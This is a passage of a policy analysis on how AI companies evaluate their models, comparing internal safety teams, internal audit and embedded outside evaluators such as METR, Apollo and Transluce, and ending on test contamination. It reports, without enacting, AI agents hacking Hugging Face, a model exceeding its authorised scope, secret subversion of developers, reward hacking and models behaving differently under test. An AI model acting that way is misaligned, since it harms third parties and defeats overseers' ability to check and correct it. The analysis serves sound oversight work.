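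*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring system adds computing overhead of about 20%. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it took to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Her title suggests that research and safety share a manager well below the chief executive. This could make it easier to stop unsafe research quickly, but it also means that one person has to balance the two.

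The Astra case shows that internal evaluators can find something costly and that the company can act on it within days, but it does not show that separation caused this. OpenAI was already under pressure because one of its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. After such an incident, a chief executive might demand caution even from a team with no independence.

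Astra also exposed a weakness in the written rules. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. The announcement had its own section on the safeguards this level requires, but it still linked to the 2025 framework, which OpenAI had said two weeks earlier it was rewriting. OpenAI therefore appears to have been deciding what the highest level required while also deciding what to do with a model at that level. Even if the new safeguards were good, this timing is awkward, because people who know which model is waiting for approval have a reason to write requirements it can meet.

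The framework describes the SAG's duties in detail, but it does not guarantee a separate team for the people who run the tests. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Whichever account is right, leadership could reorganise the evaluators without changing the SAG's formal role, and the SAG would then be judging evidence from a less independent source.

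### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The published research on internal assurance only partly describes how test results lead to decisions at the other companies, so it can't support a table like the one above. A gap in the research doesn't mean that a company keeps its arrangements secret.

Anthropic has created an Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Schuett describes its job as showing how the company's methods for keeping models under control could fail. The team is much like an advocate in Dewatripont and Tirole's sense, so somebody else needs to judge its evidence. It is unclear how the team's members are paid and whether they can delay a release.

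In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. It published a review by its internal stress-testing team and asked METR for an outside review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an example of a company compensating for doubts about its own assessment. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

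Anthropic's main rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what its models can do. The original 2023 version required the board to approve changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some board members, so ordinary shareholders do not choose everyone who oversees the executives. In 2024, Schuett found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included commitments to pause if their safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities.

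That no longer accurately describes Anthropic. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the news outlet Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Internal evaluators may have the same access and independence as before, but the company's response to a bad result now also depends on how far ahead it is.

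In 2024, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council focused mostly on upholding the company's ethical principles, according to Schuett. He saw no sign that any leading developer had a team responsible for managing all of its risks together. Citing a paper by Google DeepMind researcher Weidinger and colleagues, he writes that the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during training, but a separate team may run "assurance evaluations" before release, using prompts that the developers cannot see. This arrangement separates the evaluators from the developers and keeps the test prompts secret, but it would not stop executives from releasing a model that failed.

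### Meta's change to risk review

Meta, by contrast, reduced separation to save time. In 2025, NPR reported that the company was letting product teams and automated review replace much of the separate risk review of its products. The change applied to product reviews in general, such as those for privacy, and not specifically to tests of what an AI model can do.

There are reasonable arguments for such a change. A product team knows what it has built, and a specialist who must approve hundreds of minor changes may approve most of them without much thought. Automating the simple cases could leave specialists more time for the difficult ones. The main danger, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests, is that a team with a launch date will neglect to look for risks that are hard to measure.

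Automated review does not remove this danger if the product team supplies the information. Like the loan officers whom Berg and colleagues studied, a product manager could shape what goes into the system, for example by describing a risky feature as a small update to get a quick approval. Most who did this would probably be optimistic rather than dishonest, since they usually believe in the feature.

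We cannot tell from the report of the change whether Meta's products became less safe. To find out, we would need to compare similar products from before and after the change, or ask independent specialists to review a random sample of the automated decisions again without knowing the first result. If they found risks in 8% of the cases approved by the system and 3% of those approved by human reviewers, the change would probably have made review worse, provided the two groups were similar. Without such a comparison, a failure might be noticed only when a product caused harm months later, and nobody could say whether the old reviewers would have caught it.

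### What the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra can show

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters article based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. This is the clearest known case of internal tests stopping a planned release at a major AI company. It shows that poor test results can get from OpenAI's evaluators to someone with the power to act on them, even when that means shelving a launch.

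But it is unclear what part separation played, because it is not public whether the SAG recommended the decision, whether leadership first resisted it, or whether the deployment team itself asked for a delay. Business customers do not want an AI agent that takes unauthorised actions, so this fault threatens sales as well as safety, and a deployment team may be quite willing to report it. A stronger test of the evaluators' independence would be a flaw that harms outsiders but that customers would never notice, such as a model giving slightly more help to someone designing a weapon.

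The decision also came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when a second serious incident would have been especially damaging to OpenAI, so the company had more to lose if somebody later discovered a hidden flaw. A company might therefore shelve a model in a year of scandals and release a similar one in a quieter year, even if its evaluators and rules stayed the same.

Outsiders can learn little from one blocked release about how often a company follows its evaluators' advice, because they don't see the objections that leadership overruled. Suppose evaluators at each of two companies review 20 releases. At the first company, they object to one, and leadership blocks it. At the second, they object to five, and leadership blocks one and releases the other four. An outsider sees one blocked model and 19 releases at both companies, although the first accepted all of its evaluators' objections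 and the second rejected 80% of them.

The bias can also run the other way. A company may delay a model for safety reasons without having announced a release date, and nobody outside will know that its evaluators succeeded. Quiet overrides are probably harder to discover than quiet delays, because a company has a reason to publicise its caution but little reason to disclose advice it rejected. The simplest remedy would be for each company to publish how many times its advisers recommended against a release or asked for stronger safeguards, and how many times leadership agreed. These counts would not reveal how to build a weapon, but advisers might become more reluctant to object if each objection could embarrass the chief executive.

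### Internal audit

An internal audit team could let the board learn about overrides without relying on the executives who made them. Non-executive directors work only part-time, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Internal audit belongs to the third line in the three lines model, and its head, the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells it how far it can trust that assessment.

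Schuett lists several tasks for auditors that correspond to ways displacement can happen. They could examine how the company chooses its tests, to find dangerous capabilities that nobody is testing for. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that favour release. They could try to predict later results from earlier ones, to gauge how well laboratory results generalise to other situations. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to check whether the company follows its own safety framework or only appears to.

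Gomez and colleagues divide this work into three levels. A model-level audit checks the tests and safeguards of a particular model. A system-level audit checks the surrounding controls, such as who can use an unreleased model and whether anyone notices misuse. A governance-level audit checks who made a decision, with what information, and whether they followed the rules for overriding advice. Governance audits are the cheapest and delay releases the least, but they can miss technical failures. They cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk procedures in 2017 but had not fixed a known software weakness that attackers then exploited.

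An audit team's value would depend heavily on how many releases it examines. If a serious finding has a 90% chance of being passed on undiluted at each of three steps (evaluators to the SAG, the SAG to leadership, and leadership to the board), then 0.9³, or 73%, of serious findings reach the board undiluted. Auditors who examine one release in four and recover 80% of the lost findings in those releases would raise that to about 78%. Examining every release would raise it to about 95%. A small audit team that samples a few releases would add little information directly, though it might also make people at the earlier steps more careful.

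Audit frequency is a particular problem for AI companies. In most industries, auditors review the riskiest areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three models between annual audits. Even a faster review with a narrower scope takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Automated checks are quicker and suit material such as access records, but they can't judge whether an executive had a good reason to reject the SAG's advice. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for stable matters, such as decision rights, and more frequent checks for whatever changes quickly.

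Policies and organisation charts show auditors only what the company intends to do. To find out what it does, they also need interviews, incident records and, for many technical questions, access to the models and logs. Staff auditors can see this material without taking it outside the company's secure systems. For this reason, and because few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team with a permanent internal head who brings in outside specialists. Anyone who recently helped design a safety control should wait before auditing it.

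The most serious weakness is capture by management, which according to Schuett often happens informally. Auditors need quick answers from engineers, a reasonable budget and time to finish, and managers can make all three harder to get. The calculation above assumes that auditors recover 80% of lost findings regardless of subject, but management will try hardest to influence them when a finding threatens an important launch, so capture would do the most damage in the cases that matter most. To limit this, the board could set the audit budget and require its approval for dismissing the chief audit executive.

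Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. These are mostly associations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. In 2024, he found no leading AI developer that appeared to have an internal audit team, so nobody has measured the effect of one in AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, could change this. It requires them to assign responsibility for checking whether their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, though they can decide who does the checking.

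### Is self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety?

Some critics think that no internal reform is enough. Williams and Scurrell, both former members of OpenAI's network of external red-teamers, argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". The paper is mainly about harm to people of different ages. In one of its examples, from 2021, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Williams and Scurrell give three reasons: developers profit from release, their testers are mostly adult technical professionals who overlook how children or confused older people will use a system, and developers test before release although many harms build up over months of use.

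Only the first reason is inherent to self-evaluation. A company could hire child psychologists and specialists in ageing, and an outside firm staffed entirely by young engineers would overlook the same problems. A company can also monitor its models after release, and usually has much better data for this than outsiders. Williams and Scurrell report that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use. That is a good reason to demand more monitoring, but it doesn't show that developers can't do it.

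The profit motive is harder to remove, especially at the top of the company, where the evaluators' reporting line eventually joins everyone else's. OpenAI can pay its evaluators a fixed salary and give its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a clear role, but the person who makes the final decision still runs a company that gains from releases. The board can reverse that decision, but it also has a duty to look after the company.

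Williams and Scurrell also cite other industries that require independent oversight, including aviation and financial auditing. These examples are weaker than they look, because Boeing and the clients of accounting firms paid the people who assessed them. Williams and Scurrell accept that external evaluators can be captured too, and that audits can become rituals that produce reassuring documents but little assurance. If profit makes companies incapable of ensuring safety by evaluating themselves, much the same objection applies to evaluators paid by the companies they assess.

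The best argument for insiders is that they can see more and see it earlier. They can test a model while it is still in training, try a version without safeguards, and ask an engineer why a result looks odd. Gomez and colleagues add that insiders learn how safety procedures work in practice and can check months later whether anybody fixed a fault. Early access is especially valuable for dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face before any customer was using it, so an evaluator who arrived a week before launch would have been too late. The warning about Astra also came from OpenAI's internal tests.

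The Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra decisions are evidence against the claim if it means that self-evaluation cannot find serious dangers or stop a release, but they don't show that it does so reliably. No evaluator can strictly ensure safety, so the useful question is how many serious faults internal evaluators miss or fail to get acted on, compared with a mixed team of insiders and outsiders. Williams and Scurrell list this comparison as future research. Until someone makes it, the more defensible criticism is that outsiders have almost no way to tell whether a company that evaluates only itself is doing the job well.

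## Do outside evaluators make the measurements more truthful?

Outside evaluators have found faults that AI companies missed. It is harder to tell whether their measurements are more truthful than a company's own, because the company usually chooses the evaluators, decides what they can see and can remove parts of their reports. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies, but on quite different terms.

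### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access.

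Six METR employees now have roughly the same company hardware, office space and internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

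Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with other AI companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic cannot see their work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the colleagues best placed to spot the team's mistakes from checking its evidence.

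METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

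- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. In October, METR was the only evaluator in it.

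Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, which allows the same selective reporting as private testing on a leaderboard. Suppose they complete ten narrow reviews, three of them unfavourable. If the company approves all seven favourable reviews and only one unfavourable one, the public sees one unfavourable review in eight instead of three in ten, even though every published review is accurate. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but an evaluator in the lowest tier could not prevent it.

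Under Anthropic's own standard, which is stricter than its lowest tier, evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Independence includes holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. The choice of Accenture as an evaluator is hard to reconcile with this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. The evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which may separate them from Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic, but their employer could still lose a great deal if it fell out with Anthropic.

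Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiner. Gyges made this point in September, arguing that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. He thought METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if they were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. The terms Anthropic published in October partly answer him because they let METR publish unwelcome findings, but they do not give METR any right to stay.

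### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each has a different task, and Apollo's is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim is specific enough for Apollo to disprove, unlike a general promise that a model is safe.

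METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it. They have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

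According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will assess OpenAI's internal evaluations rather than its models. They will judge how well the evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what the score is meant to reward. This is close to the audit of test selection that Schuett wanted from internal auditors. The assessment could show that OpenAI's tests leave out an important danger, which nobody would discover by running the same tests again.

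Goodfire's role is the least like an evaluator's. It will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Early help of this kind may well make a model safer, for the reasons that favour integrating evaluators and developers, but it gives the public little independent evidence about the result.

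The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Much the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
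| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
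| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on the use of what employees say | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Recourse | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and can publish which requests OpenAI refused |

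Transluce's redaction clause is the broadest of the three because it covers "non-public information", which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns that an ordinary outsider does not. But its appeal procedure is the best. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors will receive at least one account of OpenAI's testing that management has not edited. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to that committee.

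The ban on publishing results for OpenAI's internal-only models is more worrying. Transluce will study at least one such model. If it found that the model had the same tendency as the one that attacked Hugging Face, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not find out until somebody disclosed it or the model caused harm.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones reports that the company has this power in many of the arrangements. Some screening is reasonable, since an evaluator could take valuable secrets to a competitor, but a company could also use this power to exclude someone who had criticised it. It would help if evaluators published how many people the company had rejected, which would not require naming anyone.

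Payment is less of a problem in the best-documented arrangements. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. METR takes no payment from the companies either. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator with that much outside funding does not need a contract from any company, but it still needs companies to give it access.

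### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Transluce says its own access falls short of that. This is the best evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise, because Transluce hopes to keep working with OpenAI and has no reason to make the terms sound worse than they are.

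Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor and kept the final say over much of what they would investigate. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of partners, but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the pledge. The company had presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

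OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may receive source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training), among other things, "based on what each evaluation needs". Transluce and OpenAI also have an understanding that a fuller assessment with broader access will follow in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

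The new terms do improve on earlier ones. When two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site, or 18 working days among them. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or left out key details. Apollo's six people could put in about 500 working days over four months if they all work full time.

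But extra days do not make up for narrow access. OpenAI gives assessors what they need to answer a particular question, whereas an employee comes across things that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's approach works well when everyone knows which claim is in doubt, such as whether a monitor catches a certain kind of attack, but badly for finding dangers missing from the list of questions. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI had named protection against blind spots as a purpose of outside assessment, and Von Arx complains that employees are the people who would point out those blind spots.

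Employees discuss personal matters on Slack and did not write their messages for outsiders, which is a fair argument for keeping evaluators out. A company could instead let evaluators search only its research and safety channels. They would see disagreements among engineers that never reached a formal report, which may be the most useful thing an embedded evaluator can find.

### Whom evaluators can talk to

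A company can distort an assessment by choosing which employees the evaluators interview, even if no one says anything false. Suppose 100 people work on a model and five of them know of a serious flaw. If the evaluators interviewed 20 people at random, they would have about a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving out those five. It may do this without intending to conceal anything, because managers naturally suggest people who are confident and know the official account well.

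At OpenAI, Apollo's assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But if an unlisted employee approaches them, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who doubts a manager's safety claims therefore can't discuss those doubts with Apollo in confidence. Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

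The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may misremember a test or repeat a rumour. It works poorly for matters that leave no written evidence, such as a manager's pressure to finish quickly, because OpenAI would be deciding whether to confirm a complaint about itself. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a useful safeguard only if readers take a refusal seriously.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but colleagues who believe the two employees' account may become more careful about speaking to evaluators, even if the account is wrong.

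Even moderate fear could have a large effect. Suppose again that five employees know of a flaw, and that each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluators would then hear about it 83% of the time. If fear of dismissal reduces each employee's chance to 5%, they would hear about it only 23% of the time. Fear also biases what evaluators hear in the model's favor, because employees can praise its safety without risk. An evaluator who hears few complaints may conclude that the model has few problems.

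The company could reduce this fear by promising in writing that nobody will suffer for giving an approved evaluator safety-relevant information, and by stating exactly which secrets employees must still keep. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Interviewing many randomly chosen employees would also make it harder for managers to guess who had reported a problem.

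### What redaction leaves for the public to check

By late November, the OpenAI assessments were only beginning, and Transluce had not started. The closest thing to a result was METR's report of 5 November on how far AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data on training, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The report is therefore evidence about deep access in general, not about the October terms.

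METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model.

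METR's figure was 1.9 rather than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. 1.7 also lies well within METR's interval, so the difference is not evidence of bias that an outsider corrected. The comparison does show why access matters, because an equally independent evaluator who could test only public models would have missed the most recent part of the acceleration.

METR also showed some restraint with a number that could have made a dramatic headline. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does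 not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The public cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and show competitors how to speed up too, increasing the risks that worried METR.

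This argument is plausible, and Anthropic did let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion shortly after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. But the redactions covered important steps. METR reported that it had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot judge how uncertain they should be.

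Redaction doesn't have to be this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. It opened with a statement that, except where the text said otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The two reports had different subjects, so the comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive. But it does show how a short statement of this kind can help readers judge whether they are missing a detail or the main evidence.

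When a company removes the evidence from a report, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's friendships and future access matter more. A second evaluator could reduce this reliance by examining the unredacted report and stating whether the evidence supports its conclusions, like a back-check in Gujarat. The second evaluator would need the same clearance as the first and would have to be independent of it.

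### Do evaluators who need access become reluctant critics?

An evaluator who wants access again next year has a reason to write a lenient report. In the condition for reporting a flaw, r + qF > kD + s, losing access is part of s, the personal harm to the evaluator from an unwelcome report. METR itself has acknowledged this incentive.

Some of the current arrangements strengthen this incentive. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after SecureBio finishes its review. SecureBio therefore knows that the company it is reviewing will decide whether to expand its role, though Anthropic may only intend to see how well the work goes. Similarly, Transluce will write its report on the pilot while it is still negotiating the larger assessment planned for 2027. In each case, the company could remove the problem by settling the next stage before the evaluators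 report.

Companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. This does not show that any evaluator has softened a report.

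The record so far suggests that an outside evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the rigour of the overall argument and found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access it has given any outside evaluator.

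OpenAI has also returned to an evaluator that had criticized it, signing its new agreement with METR in November. In a pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, and did not verify the fixes that OpenAI later reported, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

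These cases show that criticism does not automatically end access, but they cannot show what evaluators left out. METR is also probably better protected than most evaluators, because it has plenty of outside money, works with several companies, and is so well known that dropping it would attract attention. A small firm with one important client could not count on these protections.

Distortion can also arise when every evaluator is honest, because the company chooses whom to invite back. Suppose four evaluators are equally competent, but some consistently judge models a little more harshly than others. If the differences between evaluators follow a normal distribution and the company keeps the two most lenient, their judgements will on average be about two-thirds of a standard deviation more favourable than those of all four.

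### Remedies

The proposed remedies close different routes for displacement, but none closes all of them. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It mainly addresses access and elicitation effort, which suffer when evaluators have too little time to search. Because the standard is voluntary, it can expose these problems but cannot prevent them. For example, SecureBio disclosed that its Astra assessment had been shortened, which helped readers judge the result but did not give the assessment more time. Transluce has promised to document its conditions at OpenAI in the same way.

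METR's October proposal goes further, ideally giving evaluators of unreleased models the same access to a company's code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Timely publication and openness about redactions would make it harder for a company to put its own interpretation on a result, because readers would also have the evaluator's version.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, suggests grading audits by how much assurance they provide. Its four levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. This addresses scope and access because a company that ordered a brief review would have difficulty presenting it as a deep one. The upper levels may be a long way off, since they require evaluators to verify evidence instead of trusting the company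 to supply it honestly.

Neither grades nor minimum conditions stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator. Under a proposal from November 2026, AI companies would fund evaluators but not choose them. In the four-evaluator example, random assignment would remove the whole advantage of keeping the two most lenient. It would also protect evaluators' independence, because they could not lose the next assignment by writing a harsh report. This remedy is the closest to the Gujarat reform, in which a central fund paid auditors whom the plants had not chosen.

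Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a fund would be harder in AI. Few organisations can assess the most advanced models, and some of them have conflicts of interest with particular companies, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates. Somebody independent would also have to run the fund and decide who qualifies. A company that cannot choose its evaluator may try harder to limit what the evaluator sees, so the proposal would also have to guarantee evaluators access.

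Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The pledge gives them a reason to allow some outside assessment, and OpenAI cites it as a basis for the November programme. But the accord is voluntary and companies pick their own evaluators, so they can still choose lenient ones.

Tom's Hardware reports that some critics of private auditors argue that only state regulation would be enough. A law could give evaluators a right of entry that a company cannot revoke, which would answer Gyges's main objection to METR's position. The law could also regulate the evaluators. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. The bill addresses distortion by the evaluator more than distortion by the company. A register can help to exclude dishonest auditors, but a company could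 still choose the most lenient honest one.

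## What happens when the evaluator's test becomes a training target?

An evaluator independent of the company can count every answer honestly and still report a misleading score, because the model may have adapted to the test. In the earlier example where the training team had seen the 500 harmful requests, the evaluators correctly reported 2% compliance for a model whose true rate was about 6%. Changing the evaluators' pay or manager would not have changed either figure.

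A test can end up shaping the model in four ways:

- Test questions or answers get into the training data, which researchers call contamination.
- The developer trains the model on tasks like those in the test, without using the test itself.
- The developer scores several versions of the model on the test and keeps the best one.
- The model learns to satisfy whatever grades its answers, or recognises a test and behaves differently.

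Leaked answers usually make a model look safer on a test of behaviour. On a test of dangerous capability, such as hacking, they raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A deployment team gains nothing from a falsely high score on a capability test, but it does gain if a capable model scores low.

### Test questions in the training data

Companies train language models on vast amounts of internet text, which includes published tests, so contamination can happen by accident. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard tests were in the training data, and the report on Meta's Llama 2 identified similar contamination.

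SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can combine with other faults in a test. It consists of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated checks test whether it works. OpenAI published it in 2024, and companies widely used it to report their progress. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so errors in such tests can affect safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one.

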